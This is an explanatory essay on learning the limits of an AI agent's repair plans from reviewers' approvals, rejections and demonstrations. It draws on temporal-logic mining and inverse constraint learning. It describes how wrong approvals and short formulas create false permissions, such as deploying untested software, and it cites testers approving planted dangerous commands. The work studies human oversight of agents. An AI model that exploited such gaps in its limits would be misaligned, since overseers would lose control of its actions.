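Retries cause a similar problem. If a deployment fails, the agent may change a setting and deploy again, which gives TDDN. "T before D" allows this because a test comes before both deployments. If the reviewer wants a fresh test each time, the repair is a false permission. An early miner by Yang and Evans, which Germiniani and colleagues describe, used a template that requires x and y to alternate strictly, starting with x. Tests and deployments alternate in all the approved releases, so a learner with this template would keep the rule for T and D and block TDDN. It would also block TTDN, in which the agent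 merely repeats an unreliable test.

As long as the approvals are correct, adding templates can only remove false permissions and add false blocks, because each extra candidate rule that survives is another condition a repair must meet. It therefore seems wise to start with a long list of templates and accept frequent escalation at first.

Whatever templates it has, a learner can't learn a rule about a variable that the trace doesn't record. If the trace has no clock times, for example, "no migration in working hours" can't be a candidate rule, so the first premise fails.

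### When an approval is wrong

A single wrong approval can permanently delete a true rule. Suppose each plan in the record has a 1% chance of breaking "T before D" and being approved anyway. The rule survives 338 plans only if this never happens, which has a probability of 0.99^338, or about 3%. The learner therefore has about a 97% chance of deleting the rule, allowing the agent to deploy untested software.

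It is plausible that 1% of plans are wrongly approved violations. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers approved about 86% of the dangerous ones. If plan reviewers were equally careless, only 1.2% of proposed plans would need to break the rule to reach that 1%. To keep the chance of deleting the rule below 5% over 338 plans, no more than about one plan in 6,600 could be a wrongly approved violation.

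The chance of deleting a true rule rises with the number of plans, from 63% with 100 plans to near certainty with 1,000. This conflicts with the sample bound, which requires more plans to eliminate coincidences. There may also be a vicious circle, in which a tight envelope causes frequent escalations, reviewers who see many prompts approve more carelessly, and their careless approvals widen the envelope.

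One remedy is for the learner to tolerate a few violations, but it may then also keep rules that have legitimate exceptions. If it keeps every rule with a confidence of at least 98%, and each plan counts once, "T before D" can survive up to six violations in 338 plans. At a violation rate of 1%, the rule survives with a probability of about 94%. Suppose, however, that 1% of the approved plans are failed migrations in which the agent rightly stopped and notified the owners. "D before N" then has the same violation rate, so the learner keeps it too, and the envelope continues to block a kind of repair that the reviewer has approved several times.

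Counting violations cannot distinguish a wrong approval from a rare but legitimate exception. Approved repairs are rare exceptions almost by definition, so a learner that tolerates a few violations tends to ignore the cases it should learn from. More refined counting has the same limitation. In *LTL Learning via Sequential Analysis*, Chiariello takes traces one at a time, adds up each trace's defects with respect to a candidate formula, and accepts or rejects the formula once the total crosses one of two limits. This is an efficient way to decide how many violations are too many, but it doesn't identify which violations were mistakes.

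Another approach is to clean the record first. SMArTIC, a miner described by Germiniani and colleagues, looks for rules that nearly all traces follow and discards the traces that break them. This is risky for an envelope because the discarded traces may be good repairs, but the same search can list those traces for a person to check. In the example above, about three or four of the 338 plans would break "T before D", and about as many would break "D before N". A reviewer can reread seven plans in a few minutes and say which approvals were mistakes. Choosing plans for review is probably the best use of a high but imperfect confidence score.

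### What approved plans cannot teach

Elimination depends on a finite list of candidates fixed in advance. Without such a list, positive examples are not enough, as E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. Ammons and colleagues describe his result as a limit on their own method. In Gold's setting, a learner receives an endless sequence of acceptable plans that eventually includes every acceptable plan. After each one, it guesses the complete set. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. Gold showed that no single learner can succeed for every set that a finite-state machine can describe.

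For example, a reviewer may allow any number of tests before a deployment (TDN, TTDN, TTTDN and so on) or set a maximum. A learner that has seen approved plans with up to three tests can guess "at most three" or "any number". If it always guesses that the maximum is the largest number seen so far, it never learns when any number is allowed. If it switches to "any number" at some point, it is wrong whenever the reviewer's maximum is the largest number it had seen by then. Later approvals can't correct this mistake, because every plan the reviewer approves also fits the broader rule.

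A learner that has only approved plans to learn from can correct repair limits that are too narrow but not ones that are too wide, which is a strong reason to start with narrow limits.

In 1980 Dana Angluin showed which families of sets a learner can identify from positive examples. Roughly, each set in the family needs a telltale, a finite sample of its members that no smaller set in the family fully contains. Once a learner has seen the telltale, it can guess that set without risk of guessing too wide. "Any number of tests" has no telltale, since any finite sample also fits some maximum. With a finite list of candidates, every possible envelope has a telltale. TDN and BMN together are a telltale for the reviewer's two rules about order, so those two plans were enough.

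Searching a whole logic for a good rule would be more convenient than writing templates. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) do this for LTL over finite traces in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*. They have to rule out two useless answers. One is the formula "true", which allows everything, so it fits any set of positive examples and is as short as a formula can be. The other is the tightest description of the examples, which allows only those examples.

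Their solution is to limit formulas to a maximum size n, which counts a formula's distinct parts. They then look for a formula within that limit that holds on all the examples, where no stricter formula within the limit also holds on them all. One of their two algorithms starts with "true" and repeatedly uses a solver to find another formula that fits the examples and excludes at least one trace the current formula allows. If the new formula is stricter, it replaces the current one. If it also allows a trace that the current formula excludes, the algorithm adds a trace to a list of invented negative examples so that the search avoids that formula. The algorithm stops when the solver finds nothing more.

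To test this, Roy and colleagues generated 10,000 correct traces from each of 12 common LTL patterns and set n to 10. The learned formula was at least as strict as the true one in only five of the 12 cases, and in three with their other algorithm. In the remaining cases, the learned formula allowed traces that the true one forbids, which in an envelope would be false permissions. The traces were all correct and plentiful, so bad data can't explain these errors.

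There are several likely reasons. At least two of the 12 true formulas have more than ten distinct parts, so they were too long to find. The researchers also shortened part of the search to save time, so the first algorithm lost its guarantee. Even an exact search could have missed a true formula, because two formulas can each allow something that the other forbids. Suppose the size limit leaves room for only one rule about the release. None of the four surviving rules implies another, so each counts as a tightest formula. The learner may return "D before N", which holds only by coincidence, and drop both rules the reviewer cares about.

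This conflict matters because a reviewer who has to approve the rules would much rather read one short formula than several hundred. Elimination gives its guarantee because it keeps every surviving rule, so the safe way to shorten its list is to remove only rules that follow from the others. For example, "T before N" follows from "T before D" and "D before N", so removing it doesn't change what the envelope allows.

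Short formulas can also be too strict. Roy and colleagues learned from simulated drone flights that the drone either glides without thrust for the whole flight or never does. This is a concise, informative summary of the recorded flights, but as a limit on repairs it would prevent a drone that loses its motor in mid-flight from gliding down.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid trivial formulas differently, by preferring those that the observed behaviour satisfies but random behaviour in the same environment would often violate. This removes rules that hold whatever the agent does. The method requires a model of the environment. It also wouldn't remove "D before N", because an agent acting at random would often break that rule by notifying the owners before deploying.

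### The same caution applied to preconditions

Researchers in automated planning use the same idea to learn when an action will work. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) consider an agent that has only records of plans that ran successfully and doesn't know its actions' preconditions, the facts that must hold before an action can run. For each action, the learner first assumes that every possible fact is a precondition. If the action ever ran successfully while a fact was false, that fact can't be a precondition, so the learner drops it. It treats the remaining facts as required.

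In the release example, migrations ran both before and after the tests, so "the tests have passed" is not a precondition of a migration. "A backup exists" remains a possible precondition. If the log records whether anyone is using the database, so does "nobody is using it", because every migration ran at night.

An ordinary planning program can then search for plans using these cautious preconditions. Any plan it finds will work, because the learned preconditions include all the true ones and the learner works out the effects of actions from the same records. Sometimes the planner finds no plan although one exists, which corresponds to a false block. Stern and Juba also bound the number of records needed to make such failures rare, likewise assuming that future problems resemble past ones.

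The guarantee is easier to trust when learning from successful runs in planning than when learning from a reviewer's approvals. In planning, an action fails if its preconditions don't hold, so a successful run is reliable evidence that they all held. But a migration usually succeeds even without a backup, so the learner has to rely on the reviewer to notice that the backup is missing.

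## Learning temporal-logic rules from approved and rejected plans

Elimination uses only the approved plans and a list of candidate rules that someone wrote in advance. Other methods also use the rejected plans, and search all the formulas of a logic for one that is true of every approved plan and false of every rejected one. They can find rules for which nobody wrote a template, and they can use rejections to narrow limits that are too wide, which approvals can't do. But many formulas usually fit the same decisions, so the learner needs a way to choose among them. It usually chooses the shortest, which can be badly wrong about new repairs.

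### The operators of linear temporal logic

An LTL formula is true or false at each position of a trace, and a plan satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the plan's first action. The simplest formulas name an action. For example, B is true wherever the agent makes a backup. Larger formulas use "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and four temporal operators.

| Operator | Example | Meaning at the start of a plan | True of | False of |
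|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, next | X M | the second action is a migration | BMTDN | TDN |
| F, eventually | F T | there is a test somewhere | TDN | BMDN |
| G, always | G ¬M | no action is a migration | TDN | MTDN |
| U, until | ¬D U T | a test comes, with no deployment before it | BMTDN | BMDN |

The last action of a plan has no next action, so any formula that starts with X is false there.

The reviewer's rule "B before any M" becomes ¬(¬B U M). The part in brackets is true if a migration occurs with no backup before it, and the outer "not" forbids this. The formula's size is its number of symbols, 5. Together, the reviewer's two ordering rules, ¬(¬B U M) ∧ ¬(¬T U D), have size 11.

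### Searching for a formula that separates the plans

If a formula can be any length, it can easily separate the approved plans from the rejected ones by listing their differences. BMTDN starts with a backup, unlike MTDN, and its third action is a test, unlike BMDN's. Doing the same for the other approved plans gives "the plan starts with a test, or it starts with a backup and its second or third action is a test". *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of the field, describes such formulas as overfitting. This one fits all five decisions, but it also allows TMDN, which migrates without a backup.

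Neider and Gavran (2018), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, look for the shortest separating formula instead. They turn the search into a series of puzzles for a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values of many variables that satisfy a given set of conditions. For finite plans, the method works like this:

1. Choose a size n, starting with 1. Number the parts of the unknown formula from 1 to n, so that each part has a higher number than the parts inside it. Part n is the whole formula.
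2. Describe the formula's structure with variables. The variable x(i, s) is true if part i has the symbol s, and two further sets of variables record which parts each operator applies to. Conditions ensure that every part has exactly one symbol and that part 1 is an action.
3. For each plan w and position t, add a variable y(w, i, t) that is true if part i is true at that position. Conditions give each operator its meaning. If part i is "next" applied to part j, for example, y(w, i, t) must equal y(w, j, t + 1), and it must be false at the last action.
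4. Require y(w, n, 1) to be true for every approved plan and false for every rejected one.
5. Run the solver. If it finds a solution, read the formula off the structure variables. If there is none, increase n by one and repeat.

The loop ends unless the same plan was both approved and rejected, because a formula that lists the differences between the approved and rejected plans is a solution of some size. The formula it finds is as short as possible, because the solver has already ruled out every smaller size.

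On the five release plans, sizes 1 to 3 have no solution. At size 4 the solver can make part 1 the action D, parts 2 and 3 "next", and part 4 "not", which gives ¬XXD. The truth values for the rejected plan BMDN are as follows.

| Part | Formula | at B | at M | at D | at N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | false | false | true | false |
| 2 | X D | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | X X D | true | false | false | false |
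| 4 | ¬X X D | false | true | true | true |

The whole formula is false at the first action, as the rejection requires.

### The shortest formula is the wrong rule

In words, ¬XXD means "the third action is not a deployment". It agrees with all five decisions but gets two new plans wrong.

| Plan | Third action | ¬XXD | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMTDN | T | admits | approved |
| BTMDN | M | admits | approved |
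| TDN | N | admits | approved |
| MTDN | D | blocks | rejected |
| BMDN | D | blocks | rejected |
| MDN (new) | N | admits | would reject |
| BTDN (new) | D | blocks | would accept |

MDN migrates without a backup and deploys without a test, so it breaks both of the reviewer's order rules. BTDN includes an unnecessary but harmless backup. The agent could order the five actions in 120 ways, using each action once. At night the reviewer would accept 30 of these orders. The formula allows 96, including 72 that the reviewer would reject, and blocks six that the reviewer would accept.

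The solver and the data are both sound here. Each rejected plan lacks one step that BMTDN contains, so the deployment moves from fourth place to third, and describing that shift takes fewer symbols than describing the missing steps. Neider and Gavran prefer short formulas because people find them easier to understand, which is a good reason when an engineer wants to know how two groups of runs differ. But a short formula that separates approved plans from rejected ones may not express the reviewer's reason for rejecting them.

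A rule's length also depends on the language. If the trace recorded at each step whether a backup exists (E), and the language included "implies" (→), the backup rule could be written as G(M → E), "whenever the agent migrates, a backup exists", which has size 4 instead of 5. A developer who adds variables or operators can therefore change which rule the learner selects, even if the reviewer's decisions stay the same.

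Preferring short formulas is statistically justified because there are relatively few of them, so one that fits many independent decisions is probably close to right for similar plans. With five actions and seven operators, there are at most 48ᵏ formulas of size up to k. By the same argument as for elimination, we then need (1/ε)(k ln 48 + ln(1/δ)) decisions, which is about 370 for k = 4 and ε = δ = 0.05. Five decisions are far too few, and even 370 would support the formula only for plans from the same source, which most repairs are not.

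Separation is also more permissive by default than elimination, because a learner that searches for the shortest formula includes a restriction only if it helps exclude a rejected plan. If the agent can also restore the database, ¬XXD lets it do so at any time, because the formula restricts only deployments. Using rejections in this way removes false blocks but loses elimination's guarantee against false permissions.

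If a hurried reviewer wrongly approves MDN, the true rules no longer fit the record, and an exact learner has to return a different formula. The usual remedy is to let the formula misclassify a small share of the plans. With a tolerance of one plan in five, the shortest formulas for the original release record have size 2. One of them is F T, "there is a test somewhere", which omits the backup rule and under which the rejection of MTDN counts as a mistake.

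### How hard the search is

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) show in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* that finding the shortest separating LTL formula is NP-complete if the formula may use any number of operators that join two formulas, such as "and" and "until". Nobody knows an algorithm that solves this problem quickly on every input, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

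Learning is also hard for small parts of the logic. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) studies formulas without "not" or "until". With a fixed set of actions, the problem is easy only if the language avoids four pairs of operators: next with "and", next with "or", eventually with "and", and always with "or". Any one of these pairs makes the problem NP-complete, even with two or three actions.

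One of their proofs shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose every approved plan contains some of a hundred possible safety steps and the only rejected plan contains none. Pick a list of these steps that includes at least one from every approved plan. The formula "at least one step on the list occurs" then separates the approved plans from the rejected one. The shortest such formula uses the shortest such list, and finding that list is an NP-complete problem called hitting set.

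These results concern the worst case. In Neider and Gavran's tests on samples generated from common LTL patterns, the solver often ran out of time once the traces contained more than about 2,000 positions in total, equivalent to about 200 traces of ten positions each. They therefore tried learning formulas from small subsets of the traces and combining them in a decision tree. With the best settings, this method solved all 192 test problems, taking an average of 21 seconds per problem. The formulas were on average 1.41 times as long as the shortest ones.

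Later tools run faster by searching a smaller language first. Scarlet, presented by Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, leaves out the "until" operator. It searches formulas that describe events in a fixed order, then joins them with "and" and "or". It returns a first solution early and improves it for as long as it runs. In the paper's example, a robot should visit an office before a trash container, and the learned formula is F(o ∧ F X c), which means "at some point the robot is in the office, and later it is at the container".

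This formula is weaker than the intended rule, since a robot that goes to the container, then the office, then the container again also satisfies it. Without "until", no single formula expresses "B before any M" for plans of every length. The closest simple substitute is "there is no migration, or some backup comes before some migration". It is correct if each action happens at most once, but it allows MBM, in which the agent migrates without a backup, makes one and migrates again. Repairs often repeat an action, so an envelope needs "until".

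*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) presents Bolt, a tool that can learn formulas containing "until". Bolt lists all formulas up to size 8 and, if none separates the approved plans from the rejected ones, combines them with "and" and "or". Bathie and colleagues tested it on 15,595 problems with traces of 16, 32 or 64 positions and 5, 20 or 100 traces on each side. With a limit of one minute per problem, Bolt solved 92% and Scarlet 74%. A program that uses a graphics processor solved slightly more than Bolt on the problems it could handle, but it can't process traces of 64 positions or more.

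Bolt solved only 304 of 500 problems in one family that resembles repair, and Scarlet solved only three. Each problem has a single positive trace, and the negative traces are copies of it with a few positions changed. A reviewer who approves one plan and rejects several near-copies of it would produce traces like these.

Bolt saves much of its time by merging formulas that have the same truth value at every position of every recorded trace. This is harmless if the aim is to fit those traces, but the merged formulas can differ on new plans. In all five release plans, the notification comes directly after the deployment, so D and X N ("the next action is a notification") are true at the same positions, and Bolt would keep only D, the shorter formula. In the repair BMN, where the agent stops after a failed migration and tells the owners, X N is true at the migration but D is never true.

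The newest tool, from Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), takes the listing approach further. It keeps every formula that fits the decisions so far, up to a size limit, and narrows the list by asking about invented traces. With three propositions and a limit of 8, it generates up to 5.1 million formulas, and a run takes about eight seconds. With a limit of 9, one run generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 GB of memory. A SAT-based version was slower at every size tested.

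Current tools can handle a few hundred plans with dozens of steps each, which is probably enough for many teams' approval records. Long formulas still take a lot of computation to learn. In the release example, though, the search finished quickly with a wrong answer, and a faster solver would have returned the same one.

### Why more decisions may not settle the rule

Rejecting MDN or approving BTDN would eliminate ¬XXD, and the learner would try the next shortest formula that fits. In full LTL, this process is not guaranteed to end with the reviewer's rule. In *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)*, ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026) study when a finite set of labelled traces fits only one formula and its equivalents. For most fragments of LTL on finite traces, some formulas have no such set.

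A finite record of approved and rejected plans cannot distinguish the rule "the owners eventually hear about it", written F N, from the same rule with a long enough time limit, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake and chooses the examples carefully. If the longest plan in the record has twelve steps, "the owners hear about it within twelve steps" agrees with F N on every recorded plan. Adding a longer plan can rule out that limit, but not one at least as long as the new plan, such as twenty or a hundred steps.

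ten Cate and colleagues suggest letting an example stand for a family of traces, such as "any number of other steps, then a notification". For one sizeable fragment, a finite number of such patterns does single out each formula. A reviewer who approves a pattern has to consider infinitely many plans at once, though, which is close to approving a rule.

Limiting the size of the formulas also solves the problem in principle, because finitely many examples are enough to distinguish between a finite number of formulas. The number of examples can still be large, so it helps to limit the form of the formulas as well.

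### Restricting the form of the rule

The simplest restriction is to use precedence templates, which let the learner combine only rules of the form "x before y". The rejected plans MTDN and BMDN each break ten of the 20 candidate rules. The approved plans eliminate most of these, since a rule that an approved plan breaks can't be the reason for a rejection. This leaves only "B before M" for MTDN, and both "T before D" and "T before N" for BMDN.

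The smallest set of rules that separates the approved plans from the rejected ones therefore contains "B before M" and either of the other two. If the learner picks "T before N", the envelope admits BMDTN, which deploys the software before testing it. The table below shows how the formulas so far, and the four rules mined from approved plans alone, classify the 120 orders of the five actions.

| Learned limits | Admitted | False permissions | False blocks |
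|---|---|---|---|
| third action is not a deployment | 96 | 72 | 6 |
| list of differences | 36 | 14 | 8 |
| B before M, T before N | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| B before M, T before D | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| all four rules from elimination | 10 | 0 | 20 |

Templates improve the result greatly, even if the learner breaks the tie the wrong way. The list of differences also does better than the shortest formula, so overfitting isn't always the worse mistake. The learner could avoid the tie by keeping both rules, as elimination does, or by asking the reviewer about a plan on which the rules differ, such as BMDTN.

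The improvement depends on the template being able to express the correct rule. In the earlier example of a deployment that needs a test or a sign-off, no combination of "x before y" rules is correct, so a learner restricted to them will misjudge some plans whichever rules it chooses.

Later tools let users fix part of a formula and leave the rest open. LTLSketcher takes a formula with holes and fills them from positive and negative traces. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) fixes the whole arrangement of temporal operators, so the solver no longer has to search over them. A GR(1) formula has the form "if the environment does this, the system guarantees that", and engineers often use such formulas to generate controllers automatically. The split between environment and system could suit repairs too, since a reviewer may require a backup only if the backup server is running.

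A fixed template can still allow rules that the user doesn't want. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an analyst studying two processes that must never be in their critical sections (where they use a shared resource) at the same time. From a recorded run, an unrestricted learner may return only that process 0 starts at its first instruction. A learner given the template "always …" may return "process 0 keeps coming back to its first instruction". Both statements are true of the run, but neither is the rule the analyst wanted.

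Their tool, ATLAS, lets the analyst set conditions on the formula's structure and choose goals to optimize. The analyst can ask for a formula that starts with "always", has no other temporal operator and mentions the critical sections as much as possible. ATLAS returns the intended rule, that the two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time. Zhang and colleagues report that ATLAS solves problems earlier tools couldn't express and is competitive with them on ordinary ones.

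In this example the analyst supplies much of the rule, since someone who knows that it concerns critical sections and must always hold could almost write it down. Zhang and colleagues say they built ATLAS mainly for experts and tool builders, so most reviewers would need someone to set the conditions for them.

Plausible restrictions on the formula can also fail. In the release example, a developer might ban "next" so that the learner can't count positions. The shortest separating formulas then have size 5, and one of them, ¬M ∧ F T ("the plan doesn't start with a migration and contains a test somewhere"), admits TMDN, which has no backup. If the developer instead requires the form "always …", which is common for safety rules, no formula can approve BMTDN and reject MTDN unless the trace also records the state, such as whether a backup exists. This is because MTDN is BMTDN without its first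 action, so anything true at every position of BMTDN is also true at every position of MTDN.

### Adding reasons to the decisions

A rejection without a reason leaves several explanations open, since the plan may have broken any of the reviewer's rules. The reviewer may have rejected BMDN because it contained no test, because nobody tested before deploying or before notifying the owners, or because the deployment came third. The reviewer could identify the right explanation in a single sentence.

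In *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) learn formulas from positive examples and a person's explanation of them. Even a trace in which p is true three times in a row fits "always p", "eventually p" and "p for the first three steps", and they argue that the explanation is a better basis for choosing among such formulas than their length. Their tool, Janaka, uses a language model to generate several formulas from the traces and the explanation, then scores how well each one fits the traces. If none scores well enough, Janaka removes parts of the best formulas and uses a constraint solver to fill the gaps.

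In 17 case studies with GPT-4, Janaka's formula was better than the language model's own in 12. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, the explanation is that whenever users log in, they stay logged in until they log out or the session expires. The language model wrote a formula that begins with "eventually" where the explanation has "always". Janaka corrected this, but its formula requires that at every moment after a login, the user is using the app, is logging out or has an expired session. The explanation doesn't require this once the user has logged out. Gupta and colleagues rightly argue that Janaka's formula fits the explanation and the traces better than the language model's, but as a limit on repairs it would block harmless behaviour.

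Current language models would probably translate this sentence correctly. The weakness is the score, which measures how well a formula fits the traces but not whether it matches the explanation.

In Roy and Huang's method, a person labels traces and then explains what is wrong by answering questions, starting with a broad one such as whether events happen in the wrong order. If the answer is yes, the next question is which events and in what order. The answer becomes a hint, a property that every acceptable trace should have. In one example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. The learner needed 20 labelled traces without a hint and 16 with the hint that a delivery must follow every pickup.

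Across 36 target formulas, correct hints reduced the number of labels the learner needed by up to 16%. The reduction was modest partly because the first ten labels in most runs were a fixed starting sample. Without hints, the learner found the correct formula in every run. With wrong hints, it did so in only 54–74% of runs if it used them to restrict its search, but still in every run if it used them only to decide which formulas to compare first. A simulated teacher gave all the answers, and Roy and Huang assumed that someone had already translated them into LTL, so the study doesn't show how often real reviewers would give wrong or misleading reasons.

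A reason for one rejection doesn't explain the others. Suppose the reviewer says of MTDN "you migrated without a backup" but gives no reason for rejecting BMDN. The first reason establishes that ¬(¬B U M) must hold, and the learner can exclude BMDN with a short addition, F T ("there is a test somewhere"). The resulting formula has size 8, which is shorter than the reviewer's own rules, and it admits BMDTN, where the test comes after deployment. It admits 60 of the 120 orders, and half of those are false permissions.

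For an approval envelope, it may be safer for a team to translate the reviewer's reason into a rule and add it to the limits that elimination has produced than to use the reason to steer the search. A correct rule blocks nothing the reviewer would accept. A rule that is too strict causes a false block, which the reviewer will notice when the agent escalates. If the rule is too loose, the other limits still apply.

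## Inferring constraints from what a demonstrator avoided

A learner can also infer that a plan is unacceptable without seeing a reviewer reject it. Suppose the experienced engineer from the earlier example carries out BMTDN by hand, and the learner knows that she wants to get the new version running on the migrated database and tell the owners, in as few steps as possible. Both MTDN and BMDN would achieve this in four steps instead of five. If she is good at her job and chose the longer plan anyway, the shorter ones must break some rule. The reviewer rejected these same two plans, so this one demonstration gives the learner the same evidence as an approval and two rejections.

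Inverse constraint learning infers forbidden states or actions from demonstrations, given what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Most of the work comes from robotics, where an engineer can often write the goal as a distance or an amount of energy to minimize. The inference is sound if its assumptions hold, but it only covers alternatives that would have scored better on that goal than the demonstrated plan, and repairs tend to score worse.

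### Three routes through a hospital

A delivery robot can take three routes from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. Each route passes through one or two areas, called cells, some of which may be off limits.

| Route | Cells | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, a2 | 4 |
| 2 | b, c | 6 |
| 3 | d | 9 |

With five cells, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of forbidden cells. A nurse who knows and obeys the rules steers the robot along route 2, so b and c are permitted. She also wants the lowest-cost route, so at least one of the cells on route 1, a1 and a2, must be forbidden. Route 3 costs more than route 2, so she would have ignored it whether or not d is forbidden. This leaves three possibilities for the pair a1 and a2, and two for d, which makes six sets.

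On an errand to another ward, the nurse steers the robot through a1. So a1 must be permitted, and a2 is the forbidden cell on route 1. This leaves two possible sets of forbidden cells, a2 alone or a2 and d together.

Then someone spills water in c, and the robot has to repair its plan. Route 1 is forbidden and route 2 is blocked, so only route 3 is left. The two remaining sets differ only in whether they include d, which could be a visitors' corridor or an isolation ward. The demonstrations contain no evidence either way.

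### From cheaper routes to forbidden cells

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. The learner knows what each movement costs, how the robot moves, and where each demonstration starts and ends. It then works as follows:

1. Divide the space into cells and give each cell z a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted.
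2. For each demonstration, sample other trajectories that reach the same goal at a lower cost and obey every constraint already known. The sampler starts from one such trajectory, changes it by a random amount in a random direction while keeping it cheaper than the demonstration, and repeats.
3. Require the values of O along each demonstration to add up to 0, so that every demonstrated cell is permitted.
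4. Require the values of O along each cheaper trajectory to add up to at least 1, so that it contains a forbidden cell.
5. Have an integer-programming solver find values of 0 and 1 that meet all these conditions.

The solver returns one set of forbidden cells, but usually many sets fit. To find the cells that are certainly forbidden, the learner takes each undemonstrated cell in turn, marks it as permitted and runs the solver again. If no solution remains, the cell must be forbidden. After the nurse's second trip, this test shows that a2 must be forbidden but doesn't show the same for d.

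A long trajectory that scores better than the demonstration is weak evidence of where the constraint lies, because any of its cells could be the forbidden one. Chou and colleagues therefore also sample trajectories that differ from a demonstration at a single point. The other points are known to be permitted, so the new one must be forbidden. Comparing MTDN with BMTDN narrows the reason for a rejection in the same way.

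The gain was tested on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstrations, about 33.5 million sets of forbidden cells are possible. The table shows how many still fit after each demonstration.

| Evidence used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| demonstrated cells only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| demonstrated cells and cheaper trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

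The last three sets resemble the nurse's first trip. Two cells remain in doubt, and at least one of them is forbidden. No further task can distinguish them, because every better path through one also goes through the other.

The main version of the algorithm assumes that a trajectory breaks the constraint by entering a single forbidden cell. "B before any M" fits this assumption only if the state records whether a backup exists, so that "migrating without a backup" is itself a cell. The choice of variables also determines where a constraint applies. In another experiment, a robot crosses hilly ground and slips if the slope is too steep. When the constraint was defined on slope instead of position, one demonstration was enough to recover the true limit of 0.05 exactly, and this limit applies to every hill on the map.

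### Constraints that no demonstration can reveal

Even with unlimited demonstrations, the learner can't be certain about most of a large forbidden region. If the robot moves at most a distance Δx in one time step, Chou and colleagues prove that the learner can identify forbidden states only within Δx of the region's edge. To conclude that a particular state is forbidden because it lies on a trajectory that outperforms the demonstration, the learner must know that all the other states on that trajectory are permitted, including those just before and after it. The forbidden state is therefore at most one step from a permitted state.

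Finding only the edge of a forbidden region may be harmless for a robot, since it would have to cross the edge to get any deeper. But the learner often finds only part of the edge. If the cost is the length of the path, nothing is shorter than a straight line, so a demonstrator who drives along a long straight boundary reveals nothing about the other side. In the experiments, the cells that the learner could be certain were forbidden usually covered much less than the true forbidden region.

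Software agents can change more in one step, since a single command can delete a database. When an engineer's demonstrations avoid deleting something, they are evidence of a ban only if deleting it would have been an easier way to reach her goal. In an ordinary release, deleting old backups doesn't help, so the learner can't tell whether she was allowed to do it. But if a migration fails because the disk is full, deleting old backups becomes an obvious repair.

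### Why repairs fall outside the evidence

Chou and colleagues don't discuss repairs, but their inference has a limitation when applied to them. Suppose the demonstrated plan is the lowest-cost permitted plan for its task, with cost c*. The learner can use it to identify forbidden plans only among those that cost less than c*. If a failure then makes some plans impossible, the permitted plans that remain were all permitted before, so every repair the reviewer would accept costs at least c*. If the agent proposes a forbidden repair that also costs at least c*, the demonstration contains no evidence against it.

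There are exceptions. A failure can open up a cheaper option, for example if the broken service was the expensive one. Demonstrations of other tasks can also settle a cell, as the second errand did for a1. But a detour through places people normally have no reason to visit will rarely lie on an efficient route to anywhere else, so such repairs are likely to remain undecided.

An envelope needs a default for undecided cells such as d. If it blocks only the cells that are certainly forbidden, it lets the robot through d. The certainly forbidden cells are a subset of the truly forbidden ones, so the errors of this envelope are false permissions. Elimination errs the other way, towards false blocks. Chou and colleagues call their subset conservative, and it is, in the sense that the learner never calls a permitted cell forbidden. A reviewer who reads "conservative" as "safe" would misunderstand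 the guarantee. (Even this guarantee depends on details such as whether the learner records a point in every cell that a sampled trajectory passes through. The experiments didn't ensure this, and in one of them the learner marked some permitted cells as forbidden.)

The envelope could instead admit only cells that are certainly permitted. Without further assumptions, these are exactly the cells that a demonstrator visited. Any set of forbidden cells that fits the demonstrations still fits if we add another unvisited cell to it, so the learner can never be certain that an unvisited cell is permitted. Under this default, reasoning about the routes a demonstrator avoided doesn't allow any extra repairs. The agent can only use it to identify unvisited cells that are pointless to ask about, which saves the reviewer some questions.

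A learner can do better by assuming something about the shape of the constraint. Chou and colleagues also look for the smoothest forbidden region that fits, assuming that neighbouring cells are usually alike. This reduced errors in their experiments but gives up the guarantee. The assumption that d resembles its neighbours is also probably less reliable for computer systems than for floor plans.

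The most direct remedy is to demonstrate repairs. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that demonstrations may not be informative about the constraint if nobody chose them for that purpose. Its algorithm picks new starting points and goals so that the resulting demonstrations reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the hospital, someone could deliberately close c and ask the nurse to make the delivery. If she takes route 3, d is permitted. If she stops and phones the ward, d is probably forbidden, assuming she prefers a long route to giving up.

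### The most likely constraints

The integer program treats every demonstrator as perfect or within a fixed margin of perfect. Statistical methods allow for people who usually, but not always, choose well. These methods belong to inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as inferring from demonstrations the implicit constraints that experts follow. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible.

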